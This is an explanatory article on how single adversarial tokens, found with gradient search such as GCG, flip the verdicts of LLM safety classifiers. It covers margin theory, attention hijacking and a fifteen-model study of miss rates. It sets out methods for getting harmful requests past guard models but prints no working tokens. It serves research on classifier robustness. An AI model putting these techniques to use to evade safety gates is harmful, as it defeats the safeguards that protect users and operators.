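# Single adversarial tokens that flip safety classifiers, and how often they succeed

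## How a safety classifier reaches a verdict, and what counts as a flip

A safety classifier is a model that reads a message to or from an AI system and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that run chat assistants place these classifiers around the language model that writes the answers, as a check on harmful requests that doesn't rely on the language model's own training to refuse. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier err. In text, the smallest such change is one token, the unit in which a language model reads. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* and found that a single adversarial token fooled them 44.5% of the time on average. The meaning of that percentage depends on how a classifier turns text into a verdict and which messages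 the researchers counted.

### Tokens and the three designs

Before a language model can process a message, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies range from tens of thousands of entries to a few hundred thousand. A common English word usually takes one token and a rare one several. The vocabulary also contains fragments that nobody would type on their own, such as scraps of program code or pieces of words from other scripts, and an attacker who needs one token can choose any entry. But a token that works in a researcher's search does not always stay the same when someone pastes its text onto the end of a sentence, because the tokenizer may merge it with the characters beside it or split it in two.

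The oldest of the three designs in use is the small text classifier, which has a handful of outputs, typically one score per category of harm. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) put the moderation services of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft in this group and criticized each for enforcing one fixed policy. To get a single verdict from such a service, they took its highest category score, so a text counts as unsafe if it scores high enough in any one category.

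Llama Guard set the pattern for guard models, which developers make by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on labelled examples). Inan and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard's input contains an instruction to assess either the user's or the assistant's messages, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the categories on a second line. Each word is a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so a program can take the classifier's score directly from the probability of the first token. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the model.

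Later guards keep this arrangement but change the labels. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) describes models trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a stated policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one public benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The benchmarks set different thresholds for harm, so some apparent classifier errors are differences in policy.

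The remaining design, the judge, needs no special training for safety. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on the safety or quality of a text or the correctness of an answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function of the text and a context that holds the instructions, criteria and any worked examples. When the judge scores several candidate verdicts, it returns the one with the highest score. The ShieldGemma Team used GPT-4 as a judge for comparison, giving it their own policy prompts and converting the probability of its first token into a probability of violation. Two of the 15 entries in Bassani and Sanchez's test are also a general model, Mistral 7B, with a different prompt for each entry.

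### Two scores and a margin

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed. The operator's software inserts the message into the guard's form, the tokenizer turns the whole form into numbers, and the guard processes them layer by layer. At the last position it produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours that token as the next one. Almost all of these scores are irrelevant. The software needs two, the score for "unsafe" and the score for "safe". Let them be 3.1 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The margin is the difference:

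margin = 3.1 − 0.4 = 2.7

A positive margin means "unsafe" and a negative one "safe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion into a probability: raise *e* to the power of each score and divide the result for "unsafe" by the sum of both. With two labels the formula depends on the margin alone:

probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.7)) ≈ 0.94

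Now the user adds one token to the end of the message, leaving the request intact, and the scores become 1.2 for "unsafe" and 1.9 for "safe". The margin is now −0.7 and the probability of "unsafe" is 33%, so the verdict has flipped. The token had to lower the margin by more than 2.7 to do this. Whether a token can flip a verdict depends as much on the message's original margin as on how far the token lowers it.

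Whether a word flips a guard's verdict depends partly on the guard's starting margin. Measurements by Liu and colleagues illustrate this, although the word they tried pushes toward "unsafe" rather than "safe". They gave several guards a blank space as the whole input, and then the single word "unsafe". The first Llama Guard's probability for "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, which flipped its verdict. Llama Guard 2's fell from 98.9% to 83.5%. The word moved the two models' log-odds margins by similar amounts, about 2.6 and 2.9, but Llama Guard 2's verdict stayed "safe" because it started further from zero.

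A guard that reports high confidence is not necessarily hard to flip, because confidence depends partly on how the scores are scaled. Liu and colleagues found that several guards place most of their predictions between 90% and 100%, and that this confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, particularly on prompts written to get past safeguards. One remedy they tested, temperature scaling, divides both scores by a constant, which brings the probabilities closer to 50%. It also shrinks the margin and the effect of any added token by the same factor, so with the cut at zero, every flip that was possible before is still possible.

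Operators can also set the threshold at a margin other than zero. Blocking any message with a probability above 20% puts the threshold at −1.4, which would still stop the example message at −0.7. Blocking only above 90% puts it at 2.2, and the original message exceeds that by only 0.5. Strictly, a flip occurs when the margin crosses the operator's threshold, so the same token on the same message may succeed under one setting and fail under another.

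A guard can also derive its two scores without a verdict token. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that training a guard to predict one such token encourages it to depend on a few telling fragments of the text. Their method instead hides parts of the message and measures how well the model can reconstruct them, once given the label "unsafe" and once given "safe". The sign of the difference between the two scores still decides the verdict, but every token of the message contributes to that difference.

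### Classifiers as gates

A classifier acts as a gate when its verdict decides whether a message or an answer goes through. An input gate checks the user's message before it reaches the language model, and an output gate checks the model's answer, often with the request as context, before it reaches the user. An output gate can still catch a harmful answer after a request has got past both the input gate and the model's own refusals, so an attacker who flips the input gate may still fail to get one.

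Anthropic's system is one of the better documented safety classifiers in production. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the answer a batch of tokens at a time as the language model writes it, always together with the conversation so far. To save computing, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The probe is a weighted sum of internal numbers that the language model has already computed while writing. If the probe misses a harmful exchange, the miss is final because the stronger classifier never receives it. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges readily, and in an earlier version with the same two-stage layout, it sent roughly 10% of traffic onward.

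Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, which adds a component that scores each token of the answer. When a classifier checks continuously, a single token with a spuriously high score can also cause a whole harmless exchange to be flagged. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over a window of consecutive tokens during training.

Such false alarms keep operators from making gates stricter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that the predecessor of the Anthropic system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 of them. Cunningham and colleagues regarded that as a limit on practical use and brought the rate down to 0.05%, which over a million conversations means 500 interruptions instead of 3,800. They set each classifier's threshold by choosing an acceptable refusal rate on ordinary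 conversations. The fewer false alarms an operator will accept from a given classifier, the higher the threshold must be, and the less an added token has to lower a harmful text's score to flip the verdict.

### Edits and access

A change of verdict counts as a flip only if the edit leaves the harmful request intact. Deleting the word "bomb" from a question about bombs will probably change the verdict, but that isn't a flip because the new verdict is correct.

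An attacker can replace a token, insert one within the message, or append one at the end. Replacement is the riskiest for the attacker, since the lost token may have carried part of the request. Appending leaves all the original tokens in order. The best-known search method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), published in 2023, appends a suffix. It picks promising candidates using gradients, which indicate how a small change at each position would affect the model's output, and then tests them. Its inventors designed it to attack language models that refuse harmful requests, and Bassani and Sanchez used it against classifiers.

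Some studies search for a new token for each message, and others look for one token that flips the verdict on many messages. A per-message token shows that the classifier has a weak spot near that message. A universal token is more serious because once one person finds it, anyone can reuse it.

How the attacker searches depends on access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge, perhaps only the ability to send queries. Everything between is grey-box. Language model researchers usually call an attack white-box whenever the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Gradient search needs these weights, and many guards' weights can be downloaded. Meta published Llama Guard's from the start.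 NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. A high success rate under those conditions does not imply the same rate for an attacker who can only send queries.

### Counting flips

Four rates recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in which messages they count.

| Rate | Messages counted | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | All harmful messages | Those that the classifier calls safe |
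| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | All harmless messages | Those that the classifier calls unsafe |
| Attack success rate | Depends on the study | Attempts that succeed |
| Conditional flip rate | Harmful messages that the classifier catches without the added token | Those that it misses with the token |

Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful messages, then misses 46 after an attacker adds a token to each. If a study defines success as a missed message, the attack success rate is 46%. But the classifier missed 10 messages before any token was added. If it still misses those 10, the token flipped the verdict on 36 of the 90 messages it originally caught, so the conditional flip rate is 40%.

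An added token can also raise a margin, so the classifier may now catch some of the original 10 misses. If it catches all 10, the 46 misses are all new, and the conditional flip rate is 46 of 90, or 51%. The two totals aren't enough to determine the actual rate within that range, so a study has to report each message's verdict with and without the token.

The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time on any given message and the tries are independent, it will work at least once in twenty tries on 64% of messages. Both figures are attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that published studies mix such quantities, which they liken to a medical trial comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They ask that a study state what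 counts as success, what range of harmful requests its test set represents, and what the attacker could know and do. Two rates are comparable only if both studies state these things and use a sound method to judge success.

Bassani and Sanchez define attack success as the miss rate on harmful prompts under attack. Their average therefore includes prompts that the models missed even without an attack, like the 46% in the example. It also measures only the guards' verdicts. Bassani and Sanchez point out that getting a message past a guard does not mean the language model behind it will give a harmful answer.

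## Theory: why one token can outweigh a whole message

A guard model condenses the whole conversation into a single list of numbers and computes its verdict from that list. An added token can flip the verdict by changing the list in one particular respect, even if the request is as harmful as before. If the guard instead counted each token as one vote, an extra token could hardly change the result for a message of several hundred tokens.

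### One internal state

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text and revises it in every layer. The verdict depends directly on only the final hidden state at the last position, where the model has gathered information from the rest of the text. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) examined this state in three models that they used to judge maths answers, where it contains between 2,560 and 3,584 numbers.

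Every token in the vocabulary has a list of weights of the same length. To score a token as the next one, the model multiplies each entry of the hidden state by the matching weight and adds up the products. The margin is the difference between two such sums, so it is a weighted sum too:

margin = (*w*_unsafe − *w*_safe) · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the final hidden state, *w*_unsafe and *w*_safe are the weights of the two verdict words, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing, and *b* is a constant. Li and colleagues write a judge's verdict in the same form, with "No" and "Yes" as the two words. The difference *w*_unsafe − *w*_safe is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states, called the decision direction. If an added token changes *h* by Δ*h*, the margin changes by exactly (*w*_unsafe − *w*_safe) · Δ*h*. A change at right angles to the decision direction doesn't affect the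 verdict, however large it is.

In an invented example, a hidden state has three entries, (2, 1, 5), the decision direction is (1.5, 1, 0) and the constant is zero. The margin is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Adding a token changes the state by (−3, 0.2, 0.1), which lowers the margin by 4.3 to −0.3 and flips the verdict. The third entry, the largest, might encode that the message is about burglary. It barely changes, but it doesn't affect the verdict because its weight is zero.

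The layers before this last linear step are nonlinear, so the same token may change the hidden state differently after different messages. The formula also doesn't fit every design. For example, Lek and colleagues' reconstruction guard adds up contributions from all positions of the message.

Li and colleagues compared the hidden state with and without the added text for about a hundred successful flips per model. A single direction accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in these changes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average change pointed partly against the decision direction, with a cosine of −0.175 (−1 would mean exactly opposite), about ten standard deviations from what random directions would give. Every successful flip has to move the state against the decision direction, so the negative sign is expected. Li and colleagues therefore call the pattern an observation about successful tokens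 and claim no causal mechanism. Only about 3% of the squared length of the average change lies along the decision direction, so most of that change had no bearing on the verdict.

### Estimating the effect of a token

Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The margin depends on those numbers, and the gradient records how fast it changes as each of them changes. This gives an estimate of what a different token in the same slot would do:

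change in margin ≈ gradient · (embedding of the new token − embedding of the old token)

For an appended token, a placeholder serves as the old token. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, the gradient were (−2, 0.5), and the new token's embedding minus the placeholder's were (1, −0.4). The estimated change would be (−2)(1) + (0.5)(−0.4) = −2.2.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers. Its main target was a network that processed news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics, so the "tokens" were characters. The attack looked for the swap that would most increase the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. For a guard with two labels and a harmful message, that is the swap that lowers the margin most. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate the effect of every possible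 swap, whereas the direct method runs the classifier again on every edited text.

One calculation can cover all the swaps because a token lookup can be written as a multiplication. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that looking up a row in the embedding table is the same as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else. Unlike a lookup, this multiplication has a gradient, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses HotFlip to show that attacks and explanations are closely related, since the gradients that guide the attack also indicate how sensitive the verdict is to each part of the input.

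Ebrahimi and colleagues made a classifier mislabel more than 90% of stories by changing up to 10% of each story's characters, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Replacing whole words was much harder. For a classifier of film reviews, they required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, among other conditions. One or two replacements succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. These restrictions don't apply to an appended token, which replaces nothing and doesn't have to make sense. Low success rates for synonym swaps are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will withstand an appended token.

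The estimate extends a straight line from the current token, while the true margin follows a curve. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that a linear approximation is most accurate near its starting point, and most of the vocabulary isn't near. According to *TAO-Attack* (2026), the resulting ranking also favours tokens with distant embeddings, because a long step can make the product large even if its direction is poor. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the predicted and actual rankings of 640 candidates and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 would be perfect. A penalty for distance raised it to 0.285. The comparison covered only candidates already in the top 64 at their step, so it shows that the estimate orders these candidates badly, but not how well it separates them from the rest of the vocabulary.

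### Search, and the exact answer for one slot

GCG makes up for poor gradient estimates by checking them. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the gradient to shortlist tokens, run the model on a sample of them, keep the token with the best actual result, and repeat. Cardoso and colleagues point out that GCG assumes a token's gradient value predicts its actual effect. Even if the gradient predicted nothing, GCG would still be a random search that keeps the best of many tries, so its successes don't prove that the estimates are good.

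Zou and colleagues considered it infeasible to test every possible replacement. Their suffixes have many slots and the search runs for many rounds, and *CamoDocs* (2026) estimates that an exact check needs one run of the model per vocabulary token in each round. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can fill ten slots in about 10^51 ways, but one slot in only 128,000. At an assumed speed of 100 runs a second, testing every token in one slot takes about 21 minutes for one message and 15 days for a thousand. This takes a lot of compute but is possible, and the result is conclusive for that guard, message and slot. If the lowest of the 128,000 margins is still above the threshold, no single token in that slot can flip the verdict.

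A failed GCG search doesn't prove that no single token can flip the classifier, because the search may have missed one that does. Testing every token in the same slot on the same messages would therefore give a single-token miss rate at least as high as one measured with GCG, such as Bassani and Sanchez's.

### A toy model

A guard can withstand nearly every token and still have several that flip it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a harmful message has a margin of 4 and the vocabulary contains 128,000 tokens. Adding a token shifts the margin by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To flip the verdict, a token has to lower the margin by more than four standard deviations.

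The chance of that is about 0.0000317, so someone who added one random token at a time would succeed about once in 31,600 tries. But the vocabulary holds 128,000 tokens, so on average about four of them flip the verdict (128,000 × 0.0000317 ≈ 4). If the shifts are independent, the chance that at least one token flips it is 1 − e^(−4.05), or about 98%.

| Margin, in standard deviations | A random token succeeds once in | Expected number of flipping tokens | Chance that at least one exists |
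|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 741 tries | 173 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 31,600 tries | 4 | 98% |
| 4.5 | 294,000 tries | 0.4 | 35% |
| 5 | 3.5 million tries | 0.04 | 4% |

A guard with a margin of 4 could pass a test with a thousand random tokens and still be almost certain to have a flaw. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) includes a control of this kind, which draws suffix tokens at random from the vocabulary. Its results can be compared with those of a gradient search on the same classification tasks. The table also shows that raising the margin from 4 to 5 cuts the chance of a flaw from 98% to 4%. At a margin of 4, a vocabulary a quarter of the size (32,000 tokens) would only cut it to 64%.

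The model assumes that tokens act independently, but related tokens don't. If the vocabulary consisted of families of ten tokens with identical shifts, the expected number of flipping tokens would still be four, but they would come in groups of ten, so the chance that a message has any would drop to about 33%.

The normal distribution is a bolder assumption, because the calculation depends on its extreme tail, where measurements of ordinary tokens give little guidance. Suppose that one token in a thousand, perhaps a piece of program code or chat markup, comes from a group with a standard deviation of 3. These 128 tokens would produce about six flips at a margin of 5, compared with 0.04 in the original model. The result also depends on the assumed mean of zero. If an added token raised the margin by 1 on average, a message with a margin of 4 would flip as rarely as one at 5 does in the original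 model.

The model fails most clearly on universal tokens. If the shift were drawn independently for each message, a token that had flipped one verdict would have only a 1 in 31,600 chance of flipping the next. Li and colleagues replaced the whole answer with strings of up to seven tokens, and one string flipped a judge's verdict on 32.7% of the prompts. Part of the shift must therefore come from the added text itself and recur across messages. Together, the best ten strings flipped the verdict on 61.5% of the prompts and the best 70 on 71%, whereas ten independent strings as strong as the best one would have reached 98%. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the strongest strings working on largely the same prompts. This overlap would occur if the strings were similar, or if some prompts had small margins to begin with.

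### Uneven training data

The toy model takes the size of the shifts as given. One proposed explanation for large shifts is that some words occur far more often in safe training examples than in unsafe ones. Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method long used in spam filters, illustrates this. It divides each word's frequency in unsafe examples by its frequency in safe ones, then adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the margin. A word that is 50 times as common in safe examples contributes −3.9, which nearly cancels the toy margin of 4. A neural guard does not give each word a fixed contribution, but its training also strengthens any feature that helps separate the labels, even one unrelated to harm.

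In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) changed only one word in a science and technology story, replacing "U.S." with "China". This caused a small news classifier to move the story to the "World" category, although its main topic was still technology. The likely reason is that "China" occurs more often in world news, but the swap can't confirm this. A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, balancing the word across the categories the second time, and then repeat the swap.

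Li and colleagues did intervene on training, though at a later stage, by fine-tuning judges on examples that paired the flipping strings with the verdict "No". The flip rate for strings found with models of the same family fell from 99% to below 4% in the two judges that had been most vulnerable to them. The labels paired with a string in training can therefore change its effect, but this doesn't show where the effect came from, because retraining may suppress a weakness whatever its origin.

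They also removed every string that contained chat markup, special symbols or verdict words from the pool. One judge's flip rate on unfamiliar strings then fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, while another's fell from 98.3% to 94.5%. Those strings account for nearly all the first judge's flips but few of the second's, so the same explanation doesn't work for both judges.

### Attention

Another proposed cause is attention, the operation by which each position takes in information from earlier ones. No other operation in these models moves information between positions, so an added token can affect the verdict only through attention. Many units called attention heads perform this operation in parallel. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on, so any weight on the added token is taken from the rest of the text. If the request's share falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and nothing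 else changes, its contribution through that head falls to a third of what it was. The token may also make its own contribution that lowers the margin, and either effect could flip the verdict.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran the most direct experiments, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They studied GCG suffixes on chat models, mainly Gemma2-2B, and focused on the template text between the user's message and the model's answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template in 1,000 successful attacks, the attacks consistently failed. They then paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, and copied the attention output at the template from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Finally, they reduced the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the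 template by 90%. The attack success rate on a set of difficult prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and scores on general benchmarks dropped by at most about two points.

Together, these interventions show that information flowing from the suffix to the template drives this attack on these models. The evidence on why some suffixes work for many requests is weaker. Across 350 suffixes, the share of the template's attention output that came from the suffix correlated with the share of requests on which the suffix worked (rank correlation 0.55). Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that suffixes optimized for greater dominance worked on more requests on average. This supports a causal link, although the optimization may have changed other properties of the suffixes.

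An attack evidently doesn't need to dominate attention in the later layers to succeed. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested five chat models with the added tokens placed in front of the request. On Llama 2, these prefixes succeeded on 35% of the requests and suffixes on 40%. In the successful prefix attacks, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the added tokens, though some early layers didn't. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Ben-Tov and colleagues, because they measured contributions to the template just before the answer, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the words of the answer.

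Both teams studied chat models and strings of many tokens. For a guard and a single token, blocking every attention path from the token would necessarily remove its effect, so the result would prove little. A more informative test would measure how much of the fall in the margin comes from the token's own contribution and how much from the attention the request loses.

### Thin margins

A message that starts close to the threshold needs only a small shift to flip, but we need evidence to know how many real flips happen for this reason. The high confidence that Liu and colleagues found in several guards doesn't settle the question, because a probability of 90% corresponds to a margin of only 2.2 in log-odds, and 99% to 4.6.

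In the two single-character flips that Ebrahimi and colleagues print as examples, changing one letter moved the classifier's output a long way. The classifier had assigned the original stories to "World" with only 57% and 75% confidence, and after the change it assigned them to other topics with 95% and 94%. In log-odds, the scale on which the margin is measured, the first story moved by at least 3.2 and the second by at least 3.8. The low starting confidence made the flips easier, but shifts of that size would also have flipped a story that started at 95% confidence, where the log-odds are 2.9. Two examples chosen for print can't show how common such large shifts are.

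La Malfa and colleagues combine the margin and the size of the shifts in one quantity, the maximal safe radius, which is the distance in embedding space from a text to the nearest point where the classifier's verdict changes. To a first approximation, this distance is the margin divided by the length of the gradient, so a text is fragile if its margin is small or if the margin falls steeply as the embedding changes. For some film reviews and small networks, they proved that replacing any one word with any other in the vocabulary would leave the verdict unchanged. A study of guards could separate thin margins from large shifts by reporting each message's margin before and after the token is added.

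## Controlled experiment: one optimised token against fifteen models

Bassani and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the broadest test of a single added token and published it in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. For each of 15 models and each of 100 harmful prompts, they searched for a token that would change the verdict to "safe". They report verdicts but not margins, so their results show how often verdicts flipped, but not whether the model was already close to "safe" or the token caused a large shift.

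### Models, prompts and scoring

Thirteen of the models are guards fine-tuned for moderation. Four are versions of IBM's Granite Guardian and four are versions of Meta's Llama Guard. Nvidia made two more, Llama Guard Defensive and Llama Guard Permissive, and Google made the two ShieldGemma models. Academic researchers made the thirteenth, MD-Judge, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B. The other two entries are the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct with two different moderation prompts, one of them MD-Judge's. The models range from 1.5 billion to 9.2 billion parameters.

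The harmful prompts are the 100 plainly unsafe English requests in SimpleSafetyTests, a public set from 2023. Bassani and Sanchez describe these requests as very unsafe and warn that guards may do worse on more deceptive ones. A separate set of 100 harmless prompts served as a control for false alarms.

The experiment used GCG, the gradient search described above, to find suffixes of one, two and four tokens. Testing fifteen models on 100 prompts gave 1,500 combinations of model and prompt at each suffix length. A guard missed a prompt if it classified the prompt with its suffix as safe. With 100 prompts, each miss added one percentage point to a model's miss rate.

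Limiting the suffix to one token also makes it more likely that a changed verdict is a real flip. A suffix of 20 tokens, the length used in the original GCG attacks on chat models, is long enough to change the request. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a suffix could ask the assistant to refuse and explain the danger, in which case "safe" would be a reasonable verdict. One token leaves much less room for this, though a few single tokens might still alter a request. Bassani and Sanchez don't print the ones they found, so readers can't check.

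### Results for each model

The table gives the miss rate in percent, with the models in order of their one-token rate.

| Model | No added token | One token | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1 | 8 | 40 | 93 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 13 | 56 | 98 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0 | 15 | 40 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's prompt | 2 | 15 | 72 | 86 |
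| Llama Guard Permissive | 6 | 26 | 68 | 96 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 32 | 77 | 97 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 41 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 14 | 42 | 76 | 99 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 44 | 88 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26 | 53 | 77 | 93 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 54 | 95 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 78 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B with the other prompt | 13 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
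| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean (arithmetic) | 7.1 | 44.5 | 77.7 | 96.0 |

The number of ordinary harmful prompts a guard misses is a poor guide to how many it will miss under attack. Llama Guard 3 8B and three of the Granite Guardian models each missed one prompt out of 100 when nothing was added. With one added token, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 54, and the three Granite Guardian models missed 41, 13 and 8.

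Bassani and Sanchez classify a rise in miss rate of at least ten points as severe. A single token caused a severe rise in 14 of the 15 models. The exception was Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, whose miss rate rose by seven points with one token and by 39 with two.

### What goes into the 44.5%

The one-token column adds up to 668 misses in 1,500 trials, or 44.5%. The paper reports only this average, and the other figures here are calculated from its table. The median is 42%, so a few extreme models aren't skewing the mean much, but only three of the 15 models have rates within five points of the mean.

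Without any added token, the models missed 107 prompts, or 7.1%. Adding the token caused 561 more misses, an increase of 37.4 percentage points. The paper doesn't report verdicts prompt by prompt, so we can only estimate what share of the caught prompts the token flipped. If all 107 prompts stayed missed, the token flipped on average 41% of the prompts that a model had caught. If as many of the 107 became catches as the totals allow, the average is 49%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because GCG searches for the token that lowers the margin most, and such a token will seldom make a guard catch a prompt it had missed.

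This correction changes the order of some models. The token added 40 misses for Granite Guardian 3 2B but only 27 for ShieldGemma 2B, which had already missed 26 prompts without it. Operators care about total misses, and ShieldGemma is still worse on that count, with 53 against 41, mainly because of the prompts it missed without the token.

ShieldGemma may miss harmful prompts partly because its threshold is too high. Neither version flagged any of the 100 harmless prompts, so an operator could probably lower the threshold and catch more harmful ones, with or without the token. The control set is too small to show how many false alarms this would add. A guard that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 100, and operators of large chat services worry about rates far below 1%.

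Each of the 668 misses came at the end of a search through many candidate tokens, so the 44.5% is not the chance that a particular token will work. A token drawn at random would do far worse, but Bassani and Sanchez didn't include one as a control. Their closest test used typos, and one stray letter in each keyword brought the average miss rate to only 11.2%.

The average also weights every model equally, regardless of how widely it is used. Bassani and Sanchez list download counts as of February 2025 for the 13 guards on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Llama Guard 3 8B accounts for 56% of those downloads, and Meta's four models for 87%. Weighting the 13 guards by downloads raises their average one-token miss rate from 43% to about 56%. This is despite the popular guards doing better than average on ordinary prompts, where the weighted miss rate without a token is only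 3.9%.

Downloads only roughly measure use, though. A test script may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and run it on millions of messages. The weighted figure also depends heavily on Llama Guard 3 8B, which a newer model may since have replaced.

### Two and four tokens

The average miss rate rises to 77.7% with two tokens and 96.0% with four. Six models missed all 100 prompts at four tokens. The range across models also narrows, from 8–97% with one token to 81–100% with four.

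These columns give some indirect information about margins if we assume that the effects of several tokens add up, that the best token lowers the margin by the same amount for every prompt, and that the search always finds it. One token then flips every prompt whose margin is smaller than that amount, two tokens flip those with margins up to twice as large, and four tokens flip those with margins up to four times as large. Under these assumptions, Llama Guard 3 8B had 54 prompts with margins small enough for one token to flip, another 41 that needed a second token, and five that needed a third or fourth. For Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, the corresponding numbers were 8, 32 and 53, and four tokens were not enough for the remaining seven prompts.

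The assumptions are crude, since tokens interact and the search can fail. But the comparison suggests that Granite Guardian 3.1 2B has the same kind of weakness as the others, except that a typical prompt is two to four tokens from the threshold instead of one. Adding a few more tokens takes little extra effort for an attacker who can run the search, so the one-token rates are more useful for understanding how guards fail than for choosing a guard that will resist this attacker.

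### Why the models differ

Granite Guardian's low rates may come from training on prompts with GCG suffixes, which only its developers reported doing, according to Bassani and Sanchez. With one token, the four Granite Guardian models averaged 23.5% and the other eleven entries averaged 52.2%. With four tokens, the averages were 97.0% for Granite Guardian and 95.6% for the rest, so any benefit from the training was limited to the shortest suffixes.

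It is unclear how much training on adversarial suffixes helped Granite Guardian. The two Granite Guardian 3 models missed 41% and 32%, close to the overall average, while the two 3.1 models missed 8% and 13%. Something that changed between the versions seems to matter at least as much as whatever separates Granite Guardian from its competitors. IBM made its training suffixes by attacking general language models, Mixtral and its own Granite, rather than the guards themselves. A new search against a guard can find kinds of tokens that the training never included. Measuring the effect of the training would require training the same guard with and without the suffixes, then repeating the attack on both versions.

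A guard can also resist this attack by treating any odd-looking text as unsafe, whatever the request. Bassani and Sanchez never added GCG tokens to the harmless prompts, so their results can't rule this out. Granite Guardian 3 2B may do this, since it flagged three harmless prompts as written and 41 once each keyword had a stray letter in it. A simple test would be to add the tokens that the search found to harmless prompts and count the false alarms.

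MD-Judge was also trained on adversarial prompts, though of other kinds. It caught every harmful request that Bassani and Sanchez wrapped in 84 jailbreak templates (texts shared online for getting past a model's refusals), but missed 78% of harmful requests when the attack was a single token. Its training on other attacks evidently did little to protect it against this one.

In the most surprising comparison, Mistral-7B-Instruct missed 89% of the harmful requests under one moderation prompt and 15% under the other, although the weights, vocabulary and requests were identical. A difference of 74 points between two samples of 100 is far too large to be chance.

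The prompt could have this effect in several ways. It may raise the starting margins, and the drop in ordinary misses from 13 to 2 is consistent with that. It also determines which words express the verdict and what text comes between the added token and the verdict. In the theory's terms, a new prompt changes the final hidden state and may also change the decision direction. Bassani and Sanchez don't print the two prompts, so we can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

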